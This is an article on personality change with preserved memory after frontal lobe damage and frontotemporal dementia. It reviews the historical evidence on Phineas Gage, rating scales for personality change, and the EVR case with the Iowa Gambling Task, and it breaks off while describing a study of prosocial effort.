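# Character change with intact memory after frontal lobe damage and frontotemporal dementia

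## Memory, character and the brain regions involved

Damage to the frontal lobes, or to the front of the temporal lobes, can change a person's character while leaving most of their memory intact. A man who was patient and considerate may become tactless, careless with money and unmoved when his wife cries, yet still remember their wedding and what they ate last night. The causes include head injury, stroke, tumours and frontotemporal dementia, a group of progressive diseases that shrink the frontal and temporal lobes. *Iowa Scales of Personality Change* (Barrash, 2024) traces descriptions of such changes back to French writings of 1835. The best-known case is Phineas Gage, an American railway worker who survived an iron rod passing through the front of his brain. Hippocampal amnesia looks like the reverse condition. After damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, a person can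 no longer form or recall memories of events, but often seems much the same person to others.

"Character" means a person's lasting dispositions to care, feel, choose and treat others in certain ways, including their values. Both "memory" and "character" cover several things, and brain damage can impair some of them while sparing others.

### Kinds of memory

Episodic memory is memory for events you have lived through, with their time and place, such as the afternoon you learned to ride a bicycle. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the fact that a bicycle has two wheels, which you can recall without remembering when you learned it. Procedural memory is memory for skills, such as staying upright on the bicycle, which build up over many attempts and which most people find hard to put into words. The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed the split between episodic and semantic memory.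 As *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* recounts, he later revised it and treated episodic memory as a specialised part of a broader semantic system.

Much of the evidence for separate memory systems began with one patient, H.M. When he was 27, surgeons removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form memories of new experiences, but he could still learn new skills such as mirror drawing, in which a person traces a shape while seeing only its reflection. *Learning to remember* describes how this result pointed researchers towards several memory systems rather than one. Memory for experiences (episodic memory) therefore depends on the hippocampus, while memory for skills (procedural memory) largely does not.

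Semantic memory can survive hippocampal damage that impairs memory for particular events. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* reviews the cases of three young people whose hippocampi were injured very early in life, two of them at birth. They grew up with normal intelligence, literacy and general knowledge, but had great difficulty remembering particular events. Adults can show a similar gap. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, studied five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after an inflammation of the brain. When interviewed about their own past, the men gave an average of 33.0 episodic details, against 51.3 for healthy people, but almost as many semantic details, 5.7 against 5.9.

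*Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* argues instead that both kinds of memory need the hippocampus, since both involve binding different sorts of information together. H.M. learned some new facts after his operation, but much less well than a healthy person would. The disagreement is partly about what counts as semantic. In transient global amnesia, a sudden memory loss that passes within about a day, patients do normally on a test of general knowledge but struggle to recall and date public events such as the September 11 attacks, according to *Memory and Resting‐State Connectivity in Acute Transient Global Amnesia*. Such events are hard to classify because they are facts about the world, but people also remember hearing the news. It is fairly clear that adults with hippocampal damage usually keep much of the general knowledge they already had, but less clear how well they can add to it.

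### What character covers

Traits are a person's habitual ways of behaving, such as being patient or irritable, sociable or withdrawn. Values are what the person believes is right or worth wanting. Empathy is responsiveness to other people's states of mind, judgment is the ability to choose a sensible course of action, and self-control is the ability to hold back an impulse. One of these can change while others stay the same. Someone who sincerely believes that stealing is wrong may still pocket sweets in a shop because their self-control has failed. Someone else may be tender with their grandchildren but hand their savings to a swindler, which shows poor judgment despite intact empathy.

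Relatives' ratings of patients give this some statistical support. Barrash and colleagues analyzed ratings of 182 patients using factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that tend to rise and fall together. Each rating has a "loading" on each group, and the nearer the loading is to 1, the more closely the rating follows the group. Insensitivity to others (.76) was in a group with irritability and impatience. Poor judgment (.67) and impulsivity (.60) were in a second group with lack of planning and lack of persistence. Lack of emotion (.83) was in a third with social withdrawal and apathy, and a fourth included anxiety and depression.

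The groups are only partly separate. Correlations between them ran from .20 to .67, and many patients have disturbances in more than one. The grouping also does not establish causes. The neurologist Antonio Damasio has argued that poor decisions after frontal damage stem from weakened emotion, whereas Barrash takes the grouping of poor judgment with planning as a sign of an executive problem, meaning trouble organising and directing one's own behaviour. Factor analysis cannot show which explanation is correct, because two ratings may rise together for different reasons in different patients. The ratings also provide little information about values, since none of the scales covers what the patient believes to be right.

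Empathy needs to be divided further into understanding what another person feels and being moved by it, which researchers often call cognitive and affective empathy. A confidence trickster, for example, may understand a victim's feelings very well without being moved by them. Davis (1980), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*, finds this distinction in Adam Smith's work of 1759. Davis complained that questionnaires of the time combined both into a single score, so nobody could tell which one was affecting behaviour. When he measured them separately in more than 1,100 students, the tendency to take another's point of view and the tendency to feel concern correlated at only .33 in men and .30 in women, so each accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the other.

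Being moved by another person's trouble can mean feeling concern for that person or feeling distressed oneself, and this distress may lead a bystander to walk away. Among the students Davis studied, the two responses were almost unrelated, with correlations of .11 in men and .01 in women.

### Where the regions are

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in the inner side of each temporal lobe, which lies behind the temple and ear. Because there is one on each side, lasting, severe amnesia usually requires damage to both. The loss of tissue can look modest on a scan. In the five men whom McCormick and colleagues tested, the left hippocampus was about a sixth smaller than in healthy people and the right about an eighth smaller, and the scans showed no significant loss of grey matter elsewhere.

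The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower part of the frontal lobes near the midline, above the eye sockets. It helps assign value to options and is involved in social emotion. The outer, upper surface of the frontal lobes is more involved in planning, shifting attention and holding information in mind. *The prefrontal cortex* distinguishes a syndrome of orbital and ventromedial damage, which tends to disturb emotion, motivation and social conduct, from a syndrome of damage to the outer side, which tends to disturb attention, planning and mental flexibility. The vmPFC is strongly connected to the hippocampus, and the two are often active together when people recall their past or imagine a scene.

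The insula is an area of cortex folded beneath where the frontal and temporal lobes meet. It receives signals from inside the body, such as those from a racing heart or a churning stomach, and contributes to emotional feeling. The anterior temporal lobes, the front ends of the temporal lobes, support semantic memory. The right one is especially important for knowledge of people and emotions.

Character does not reside in any one of these regions. *Cognitive and Affective Perspective-Taking* covers work on frontotemporal disease that links lower perspective-taking scores to the right outer frontal cortex, the tip of the temporal lobe and several deeper structures. Attempts to match single traits to single regions have had little success after head injury, which often damages several areas at once. A systematic review, *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, found poor evidence for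 reliable links. Among eleven published cases of irritability, eight involved the frontal lobes and four the temporal lobes, and some involved both.

### Sudden lesions and progressive disease

A lesion from a stroke, an operation or an injury has a known date and a fairly fixed boundary. Relatives can compare the person before and after the damage, and researchers can study what the missing tissue used to do. Behaviour in the first weeks is misleading, because swelling, shock and life in hospital all affect it. Barrash recommends waiting at least four months before asking a relative to rate lasting changes.

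Frontotemporal dementia has no clear date of onset. The damage begins in some regions, spreads to connected ones and may have been under way for years before anyone suspects an illness. A family may first attribute the changes to stress or a failing marriage. This makes it harder to establish what the person was like before the illness, and anyone collecting ratings from a relative has to make sure the relative is thinking of a time before the first subtle changes. Because the damage spreads, a finding of intact memory applies only to the stage at which the patient was tested, and the same patient may fail the same test two years later.

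### How researchers measure a change of personality

Ordinary tests of thinking can miss these changes altogether. Some patients score normally in the clinic but cannot keep a job or a marriage. Many patients also have poor insight, meaning that they are not accurately aware of their own deficits or changed traits. Researchers therefore ask an informant, usually a spouse, relative or close friend who knew the person well before the illness and still sees them regularly.

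The Iowa Scales of Personality Change consist of 30 scales, each rated from 1 to 7. An informant gives two ratings on each scale, one for the years before the illness and one for the present, except for lack of insight, which has only a present rating. A 3 means average for someone of the patient's age, sex and background. The scale has two points on the better side of average and four on the worse side, which is meant to stop informants from bunching their answers around the middle.

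On the insensitivity scale in the *Iowa Scales of Personality Change* (Barrash, 1997), a person rated 3 can usually tell when others are upset and mostly avoids hurting them. A person rated 5 is wrapped up in his own circumstances and tends to say things that hurt or embarrass people. A person rated 7 often cannot tell that someone is unhappy even when it is obvious to everyone else, and may repeat an offence after others have pointed it out.

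To score the scale, the examiner subtracts the earlier rating from the present one. An "acquired disturbance" normally requires a change of at least 2 points and a present rating of at least 4:

| Before | Now | Change | Acquired disturbance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | No, the change is too small |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | No, the person is now average |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | Yes, by a special rule, since the scale goes no higher |

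The 30 scales are not summed, because a total would hide which traits had changed. Four of them (frugality, vanity, manipulativeness and "Type A" busyness) act as checks. Brain damage is not expected to make these much worse, so an informant who reports large increases in them may be exaggerating everything else. The checks cannot remove the method's main weakness, which is that the informant usually rates the "before" from memory, after months or years of living with the "now". A grieving wife, for example, may remember her husband as kinder than he was.

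The insensitivity scale also does not separate failing to understand feelings from failing to consider them. Researchers make that distinction with the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire Davis developed with his students. It has 28 statements in four sets of seven, covering perspective taking, empathic concern, personal distress and absorption in fiction. One statement in the empathic concern set is "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me." The person rates each statement from 0 (does not describe me well) to 4 (describes me very well). Some statements describe a lack of the quality, such as "Other people's misfortunes do not usually disturb me a great deal", so the scorer reverses their ratings, and a 4 becomes a 0. Each set gives a score from 0 to 28, and a higher score means more of the quality.

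Dementia researchers have reworded the statements in the third person for informants to answer, and many score each answer from 1 to 5. *Enhanced Positive Emotional Reactivity Undermines Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* uses this version, in which scores for each set of statements range from 7 to 35. A score of 21 on this version equals 14 on the original, so raw scores from two studies may not be directly comparable.

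The original index has no "before" rating, so in *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease*, Sollberger, Rosen and colleagues (2014) had informants complete it twice, once for the patient's present state and once for the time before the disease. They took the difference as the change in concern.

The perspective-taking statements measure whether someone habitually tries to see the other side, so a patient who could work out what his daughter feels but never bothers will score as low as one who cannot. Memory loss can also be mistaken for a loss of empathy. *Processing of Self versus Non-Self in Alzheimer's Disease* omitted the fiction scale because the statements on it depend on following a story, which is hard for someone who forgets how it began.

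### Single and double dissociation

Suppose a patient can no longer recognise faces after a stroke but can still read. Losing one ability while keeping another is called a single dissociation. It suggests that the two abilities rely on different parts of the brain, but recognising faces may simply be harder than reading, so that any damage would affect it first.

Suppose a second patient cannot read but recognises faces easily. Task difficulty alone cannot explain both cases, because each patient can do what the other cannot. Neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation when one patient or group loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A. Memory and character would fit this pattern only if people with hippocampal amnesia keep their character, and relatives' ratings of the five men in the study by McCormick and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do.

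## What the records show about Phineas Gage

Phineas Gage is the usual first example of someone whose character changed after a brain injury while his memory survived. Barker (1995), in *Phineas among the phrenologists*, calls his the index case for personality change from frontal lobe damage, the one that defined the condition for later doctors. Yet there is very little evidence about him. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan has spent years tracing it, and his *Phineas Gage* (2008) lists only four primary sources: two reports by John Martyn Harlow, the village doctor who treated Gage, a paper by the Harvard surgeon Henry Bigelow, and a few facts that another physician, J. B. S. Jackson, added in 1870.

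### The accident and the first weeks

Gage was the 25-year-old foreman of a gang blasting rock for a railway near Cavendish, Vermont. To set a charge, a worker poured gunpowder into a hole drilled in the rock, covered it with sand and packed it down with an iron rod called a tamping iron. On the afternoon of 13 September 1848, Gage's rod struck a spark before anyone had covered the powder with sand. The explosion drove the rod, which was 3 feet 7 inches long and weighed about 13 pounds, in under his left cheekbone, behind his left eye and out through the top of his head.

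Gage spoke within minutes, rode upright in an ox cart to his lodgings and climbed the stairs with a little help. Two days later he was delirious. Infection then left him barely conscious, and his friends had a coffin ready. Harlow opened an abscess in his forehead, which released about eight ounces of pus, and Gage slowly improved. By 11 October he could say how the accident had happened and how long he had been in bed.

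Harlow published a first report in December 1848 and a fuller one, *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, in 1868. In his entry for 15 October 1848, he wrote that Gage correctly remembered events from before and after the injury, but was "exceedingly capricious and childish" and would not accept restraint. According to the first report, Gage's memory was as perfect as ever, but he misjudged sizes and sums of money and would not have sold a few pebbles for $1,000. In mid-November Gage walked to a shop, asked the prices and paid the right amount, but did not seem to care what things cost.

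These notes date from too early in his recovery to show much about his lasting traits. Harlow's best-known description is of Gage in April 1849, seven months after the accident, when he returned to Cavendish and asked for his old job.

### What Harlow said had changed

Before the accident, the contractors had considered Gage their most efficient and capable foreman. People who knew him thought him shrewd, energetic and persistent in carrying out his plans. After it, the contractors would not take him back, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage." Harlow described him as fitful and irreverent, and at times grossly profane, which he had not been before. He showed little deference to other men and was impatient with advice or restraint that conflicted with his wishes. He could be very obstinate, but he kept making plans and dropping them for others.

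Most of this concerns self-control and judgment. Harlow did not report that Gage had stopped caring about other people or could no longer tell what they felt. Gage's mother told Harlow that her son entertained his young nephews and nieces with invented stories of his adventures, and that he became very fond of children, horses and dogs. This does not prove that his empathy was normal, but no primary source describes him losing it. Harlow also did not write about whether Gage's beliefs about right and wrong had changed.

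Harlow thought the injury had affected Gage's intellect as well as his character. He called Gage a child in intellectual capacity, and concluded in 1868 that the mental recovery was "only partial", with the intellectual faculties "decidedly impaired, but not totally lost".

When Jackson enquired in August 1849, Gage's family told him that Gage had recovered, but his mother thought his memory was somewhat impaired, though not enough for a stranger to notice. Living with him, she may have noticed lapses that a doctor's questions missed, or she may have mistaken poor concentration for forgetting. It is impossible to tell which, because nobody ever assessed Gage's psychology in detail, as *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* points out. Later patients with frontal damage, such as the man known as EVR, took formal memory tests. For Gage, "intact memory" means that he could answer Harlow's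 questions about his past and manage everyday business.

### Bigelow's opposite verdict

Bigelow observed Gage in Boston for several weeks in the winter of 1849–50. His main purpose was to convince the many doctors who did not believe that the rod had gone through Gage's brain. He drilled a hole through another skull along the supposed path, widened it until the rod fitted, and found that the resulting bone loss closely matched Gage's injury. In *Case of Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head* (1850), Bigelow wrote that Gage had "quite recovered in his faculties of body and mind", apart from the sight of one eye.

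Each doctor's verdict on Gage suited his own theory of the brain. Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, notes that Harlow was drawn to phrenology, which assigned each mental trait its own organ in the brain, while Bigelow rejected the idea that separate functions have separate places. Macmillan suspects that Bigelow meant only that Gage's muscles and senses worked normally. Schleim suggests that Gage may also have improved in the months between the two examinations.

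Bigelow also could not easily have noticed a change of character, because he had not known Gage before the accident. Harlow could draw on the opinions of Gage's employers and friends, who had known him before it. Modern rating scales use this kind of informant evidence, although Harlow collected it informally and waited almost twenty years to publish it.

### Gage's working life and the idea of a social recovery

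Gage was back at work on the family farm within about four months of the accident. He later exhibited himself and his tamping iron in New England towns and at Barnum's American Museum in New York. From about 1851 he worked for a year and a half at Jonathan Currier's livery stable and coach business in Hanover, New Hampshire. He then went to Chile with a man who was setting up a coach line, and spent several years there looking after horses and driving a six-horse coach.

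Harlow dated Gage's departure for Chile to August 1852. The University of Akron's *Psychosocial Adaptation* describes a note from August 1854, apparently in Gage's handwriting, asking that his tamping iron be given to a man who was probably a relative. If Gage was still in New England then, he spent about five years in Chile rather than seven, but he could have sent the note from abroad.

Gage's work in Chile was demanding. On the route he probably drove, between Valparaíso and Santiago, the coach left at four in the morning and took 13 hours to cover about 100 miles of poor road. The driver had to see to the horses, load the luggage, collect fares and keep the passengers comfortable. Gage also had to learn the passengers' language. These details come from an advertisement and other descriptions of the route, since no eyewitness account of Gage at work has been found.

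Macmillan hypothesizes that this routine helped Gage make a "social recovery". A driver does much the same tasks in the same order every working day, so each task prompts the next, and a person who struggles to hold on to a plan has less need to make one. With enough repetition, he may regain some control over his impulses and relearn how to get on with people.

The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria used a similar principle to rehabilitate soldiers with brain wounds. He had found that children who had to press a button for one coloured light, but not for another, did much better when the task was paired with words. At first the experimenter said "press" or "not press", then the child said it aloud, and finally the child said it silently. Luria's programmes for soldiers likewise began with external cues and aimed to restore the patient's use of inner language to direct his own behaviour.

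The University of Akron also describes a woman who suffered severe damage to the underside of both frontal lobes at 17. She was uninhibited for ten years, until she moved in with a man who wrote out a daily programme of personal and household tasks for her to do in a fixed order. After two years, she could look after herself, shop and do housework, though she remained childish and mildly irritable, with impaired memory.

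The best direct evidence for Gage's recovery is a remark by Henry Trevitt, a doctor who was in Valparaíso in 1858 and 1859. Trevitt said he knew Gage well and that Gage was in good health, "with no impairment whatever of his mental faculties". But Trevitt, like Bigelow, had not known Gage before the accident, and a doctor of the time might not have counted bad temper or swearing as such an impairment. The University of Akron's *The Phineas Gage story* acknowledges that nothing is known about how well Gage did his work for Currier or in Chile. Macmillan, in *More About Phineas Gage, especially after the accident*, calls the argument for a social recovery "frankly speculative", though he thinks the changes Harlow described may have lasted only three or four years.

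Gage's steady work is good evidence that he was not the helpless drifter of later legend, but weaker evidence that his old character returned, because a strict routine can help a person cope with a lasting trait. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* cites a patient who still had clear personality changes 60 years after an injury with an iron bar, yet was well integrated socially, largely because of family support.

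Gage fell ill in Chile and joined his family in San Francisco in 1859. His mother said he was anxious to work, and he found a job on a farm. In February 1860 he began to have epileptic seizures. He then moved from job to job, always finding something that did not suit him. He died on 21 May 1860. Harlow gave the year as 1861, but burial records show that this was wrong. Some later writers took the restlessness of these last months as typical of Gage's whole life after the accident.

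### Where the iron went

Nobody performed an autopsy. When Gage's family had his body exhumed for Harlow some years later, only the skull was left to study. Every estimate of the brain damage therefore starts from holes and cracks in bone. Three modern attempts used computer models:

| Reconstruction | Method | Estimated damage from the rod |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna Damasio and colleagues, 1994 | A model of another person's skull, stretched to fit measurements of Gage's | Both frontal lobes, the left more than the right |
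| Ratiu and Talos, 2004 | CT scans of Gage's own skull | The left frontal lobe only |
| Van Horn and colleagues, 2012 | The same CT scans, combined with brain scans of 110 healthy men | Mainly the left frontal lobe, with some damage to the left insula and left temporal lobe |

The main disagreement is over whether the rod crossed the midline. Ratiu and Talos noticed that the entry hole in the skull is narrower than the rod. They concluded that the skull must have hinged open along a fracture as the rod passed through, and that the soft tissues then pulled it shut. On this account, the rod came out slightly left of the midline and missed the right frontal lobe.

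Van Horn, Irimia and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage*, worked out which paths the rod could have taken, given the marks on the skull, and chose the one closest to the average. This path also stayed on the left side of the brain. They then fitted images of the healthy men's brains into Gage's skull and calculated that the rod would have hit about 4% of the grey matter of the cortex and 11% of the white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions. Many of the severed fibres would have run to other lobes and to the right side of the brain, so regions the rod never touched may have worked less well.

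Bigelow thought the rod must have struck the right side of Gage's brain, because about a third of the hole he drilled in another skull lay to the right of the midline. Jackson's catalogue entry for Gage's skull, reproduced in Art and Medicine, also describes one of the openings as extending slightly across the midline. Harlow, who had put his finger into the wound, believed the right side was unharmed. The case for damage on the left alone is stronger, since both later models used Gage's actual skull. However, the models are not fully independent because they relied on the same scans.

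Damasio and her colleagues compared Gage with modern patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). In the model by Van Horn and colleagues, however, the rod destroyed about 91% of the left orbital sulcus, a groove above the eye socket, but only about 8% of the medial orbital sulcus, which lies nearer the midline. If that model is right, Gage is a doubtful example of vmPFC damage.

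None of the models can include all the damage to Gage's brain. Macmillan points out that bone fragments, bleeding and infection would all have destroyed more tissue. The exact position of the brain inside his skull is also unknown, and averaging the brains of other men does not reveal it.

### How the story grew

Harlow's summary of the mental changes is less than 200 words long. Macmillan compared it with later accounts and found that they had turned Gage into a violent, boastful, drunken bully who would not work, drifted around fairgrounds as a freak and died penniless. Harlow did not mention drinking or sexual behaviour.

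The University of Akron traces some of the invented claims about Gage to their likely origins. Descriptions of him as slovenly or sexually altered came from accounts of patients who had brain surgery in the 1930s. The fairground stories probably arose because people now remember Barnum for his circus rather than his museum. The claim that Gage was a liar seems to come partly from the tall tales he told his nephews and nieces.

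The exaggeration persists in scientific writing. Schleim assessed 25 journal articles on Gage published between 1994 and 2020. Of these, 23 reported a change of personality, 13 stressed behaviour resembling psychopathy, such as lying or violence, and only four mentioned his recovery. Only one considered another explanation for his conduct, that people may have shunned him because of his disfigured face. Textbooks may be somewhat better. Richard Griggs checked 23 introductory psychology textbooks, and Schleim reports that Griggs found their descriptions generally accurate, though only about half covered Gage's later life. But according to the British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don't tell you about Phineas Gage*, the same study found that most of the books contain distortions, omissions or inaccuracies.

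Schleim still thinks it likely that Gage behaved differently after the accident. That seems right, because the contractors had valued him highly and had an interest in getting a good foreman back. The case supports the modest claim that a man with severe damage to his left frontal lobe could remember his past but behave so differently that people who knew him well remarked on it. It cannot show that the change was permanent or that damage to one particular region caused it, and it is no real evidence that frontal damage destroys empathy or moral belief.

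### How common such changes are

A single patient also cannot show how often brain injury changes personality. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, the systematic review published in August 2026, covers 101 studies, 17 of which gave figures that the reviewers could combine. The reviewers separated looser descriptions of personality change from the formal diagnosis of secondary personality disorder, which applies when a medical condition has caused a lasting change of personality. About 29% of patients had this diagnosis, and the estimate changed little when the reviewers tested it in different ways.

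The estimate for personality change in a broader sense, such as a relative's report that the patient had changed, was 68%. It was much less reliable, because leaving out one unusual study raised it to 74%, while adjusting for small studies that may have gone unpublished lowered it to 43%.

The changes usually lasted. In one group of people with severe head injuries, relatives reported a changed personality in 60% of patients after one year and 74% after five, though fewer families took part the second time. In a Danish group, the figure fell from 80% after two and a half years to 60% after 10 to 15 years. These figures describe whole groups, so individual patients could still have improved, as Gage may have done. In another small study, most patients and most relatives said five years after the injury that there had been a change, but they hardly agreed on which traits had changed.

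The review's evidence on lesion location is as weak for other traits as it is for irritability. The frontal lobes were involved in all five published cases of impulsivity and also in all five of apathy, which is almost the opposite problem. Doctors may also be more likely to publish a case when the damage is where they expect it to be. In a study of 28 patients, scores for neuroticism, addiction and criminality rose regardless of where the injury was.

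Definitions of personality also varied across the studies. Many studies included depression or fatigue, and eight included forgetfulness or other memory problems. The review's percentages therefore do not measure the proportion of people whose character changes while their memory stays intact.

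## How ventromedial prefrontal damage alters valuation and choice

Unlike Gage, EVR had formal tests and brain scans. He was an accountant whose work and family life collapsed after surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described him in 1985, and his case helped draw researchers' attention to the vmPFC.

### EVR's test scores and his life

Before the operation, EVR was the financial controller of a house-building firm, a married father of two and a leader in his community. His tumour was a meningioma, which grows from the membranes around the brain. Its removal left damage to the vmPFC on both sides, and scans showed nothing wrong elsewhere.

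Afterwards EVR scored normally or better on almost every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and executive function, according to Schneider and Koenigs (2017) in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that his memory was above average. Yet he lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised. He went into business with a man of doubtful reputation and went bankrupt. He was divorced twice in two years and had to move in with his parents. The changes were still there eight years later, and because he was plainly intelligent, some people thought he was malingering.

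He also struggled with small decisions, and could spend hours trying to choose a restaurant without settling on one. *Economic and social values in the brain* quotes a 1985 report that he "discussed each restaurant's seating plan, particulars of menu" and other details.

Eslinger and Damasio called EVR's condition "acquired sociopathy", a term that suggests cruelty or crime, although his behaviour mostly harmed himself. His conduct towards others also changed. Later accounts stress his loss of tact and disregard for social conventions, but his poor judgment is the best-documented part of the case.

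Memory tests mostly measure how well a person learns new material, such as a list of words, so they do not show whether he remembers his own past. A similar patient known as Elliot could recount his life accurately, including the disasters that followed his operation, which suggests that memory of one's own past can survive this kind of damage. But memory is not always intact after vmPFC damage. Schneider and Koenigs list confabulation, in which a person sincerely reports things that never happened, among its possible effects. Some patients also have trouble imagining future or fictional scenes.

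### What relatives report

Barrash, Tranel and Anderson (2000), in *Acquired Personality Disturbances Associated With Bilateral Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Region*, used the Iowa Scales to test whether other patients change as EVR did. Relatives rated seven people with vmPFC damage on both sides, 14 with other prefrontal damage and 36 with damage outside the prefrontal cortex. All seven people with vmPFC damage had developed the same problems: dampened emotion, poorly controlled emotional reactions, bad decisions (especially social ones), difficulty pursuing goals, and a striking lack of insight.

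The vmPFC group became apathetic, irritable, indecisive and socially inappropriate more often than the 36 patients whose prefrontal cortex was intact. Insensitivity to others was not among the reported differences. With only seven patients in the vmPFC group, this could easily be due to chance, but the results are therefore clearer for emotion and judgment than for concern about other people.

A larger comparison partly confirmed this picture. In *Dimensions of personality disturbance after focal brain damage*, Barrash, Asp and colleagues (2011) compared 28 patients with vmPFC damage with 96 who had damage elsewhere. The vmPFC group had more disturbed social behaviour and more trouble with planning and decisions, but they were not significantly more irritable, and the two groups had very similar levels of distress.

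The 182 patients whose ratings fell into four groups of traits also took memory tests. Their average score was 100.2, compared with a population average of 100. *Lesions in different prefrontal sectors are associated with different types of acquired personality disturbances* (Barrash, Bruss and colleagues, 2022) found no significant correlation between any test score, including memory, and the group of traits that covers insensitivity, irritability and inappropriate behaviour. Problems with planning and persistence did go with lower memory scores, but memory scores explained nothing further about these problems once the researchers took account of a timed test of executive function. This is better evidence than any single case that a person can become inconsiderate without losing memory.

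### The Iowa Gambling Task

Standard tests give the patient a well-defined problem and instructions, which people rarely have in everyday life. In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa introduced a card game that is closer to real decisions because the player has to learn the risks from experience.

The player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and chooses cards one at a time from four decks, without knowing that the game ends after 100 cards. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. In the original version, the decks pay as follows:

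| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five losses, $1,250 in total | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One loss of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five losses, $250 in total | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One loss of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look better because each card wins twice as much as a card from C or D. In deck B, the first loss comes on the ninth card. After eight cards the player is $800 ahead, compared with $400 for eight cards from deck D. The ninth card pays $100 but costs $1,250, which leaves the player $350 down, and the tenth reduces the loss to $250. Deck A reaches the same result through smaller, more frequent losses. On average, each card from A or B loses $25, and each card from C or D gains $25.

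Healthy players usually try all the decks, lean towards A and B at first, and gradually move to C and D. Patients with vmPFC damage tend to keep returning to A and B. Later studies found the same problem, and patients who took the test again still had it.

The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats and is a sign of emotional arousal. After playing for a while, healthy players began to show a rise just before they took a card from a bad deck, but the vmPFC patients did not.

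### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio explains these results with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). According to the hypothesis, when a player loses $1,250 on a card from deck B, their heart speeds up and their palms sweat, and the vmPFC links the deck to that bodily reaction. When the player next reaches for deck B, the vmPFC sets off a weaker version of the reaction, either in the body itself or in the brain areas that represent the body's state. The resulting unease, the "marker", puts the player off the deck before they have added up its wins and losses.

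On this account, a patient with vmPFC damage still reacts emotionally when he loses money but gets no emotional warning before the next risky choice. He may know that the deck is risky, but the knowledge does not make him uneasy, so he chooses it for the immediate $100. The same idea could explain why EVR spent evenings choosing a restaurant. If no option feels better or worse than another, he has to compare them point by point, which can go on indefinitely.

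The hypothesis therefore explains how weakened emotion leads to poor decisions, as Damasio proposed. It also explains why a patient can reason well in the clinic but badly at home, since most clinical tests do not require them to care about the outcome.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that players may know which decks are bad. In a 1997 study, Bechara and his colleagues paused the game at intervals to ask players what they had noticed. Healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat when considering them, before they could explain what was wrong with them. This suggested that feelings guided their choices before they knew which decks were bad. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more specific questions and found that by the time players chose well, they could usually say which decks were better. If so, ordinary reasoning could account for their choices,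 and the sweating might be a side effect.

Bechara and his colleagues replied that the hypothesis requires only that emotion helps people act on what they know, whether or not that knowledge is conscious. The best support for this reply comes from the 1997 study, in which three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Maia and McClelland's result weakens the claim that feeling comes before knowledge, but it does not explain why these three patients failed to use what they knew.

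Another objection is that decks A and B begin with large wins, so players have to learn to like them and then reverse that preference. Patients with vmPFC damage also struggle in simpler games when the winning option changes. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks' losses came early. The vmPFC patients then did about as well as healthy people, while patients with damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes still did badly.

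Patients who avoid a bad deck when its losses come early must have some way of learning from loss. This contradicts a simple version of the hypothesis, which implies that they are insensitive to every bad outcome. A defender of the hypothesis can still argue that patients fail to reverse because they lack the emotional warning that normally makes a person abandon a favourite deck.

Patients with vmPFC damage also have trouble with choices that don't require them to reverse a learned preference. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients who were slow to learn which of two decks won more often, even before the odds changed. Others had inconsistent preferences, such as preferring X to Y and Y to Z but then choosing Z over X. In another study, patients kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it. Together, these results suggest that vmPFC damage makes it harder for people to keep track of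 what things are worth to them when they choose.

The claim that these patients feel less is also disputed. Several studies found weak skin responses to emotional pictures, music or the prospect of a startling sound, but in another, vmPFC patients reported normal feelings when researchers tried to change their mood. Studies of regret also have conflicting results, perhaps because some patients' damage extended into the outer part of the orbital cortex, above the eye sockets.

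Besides vmPFC damage, low scores on the gambling task can result from hippocampal amnesia or from damage to the outer frontal lobes that impairs executive function. But in a study of 344 patients, low scores were most strongly linked to vmPFC damage, whereas poor executive function was linked to damage in the outer frontal lobes and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface above the vmPFC. The vmPFC clearly matters for choices based on value, but *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* notes that researchers still have no widely agreed account of what it does.

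### Effort for oneself and for someone else

Only the player can benefit in the gambling task, so it cannot be used to test whether patients care less about other people. In sharing games, both the patient and another person can benefit, so a patient who gives away little money may value the other person's welfare less or value his own money more.

Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, separated the two by requiring people to exert effort. They tested 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Most of the patients had suffered bleeding around the brain, always at least two years earlier. The three groups were similar in age, sex, apathy and scores on a short cognitive test.

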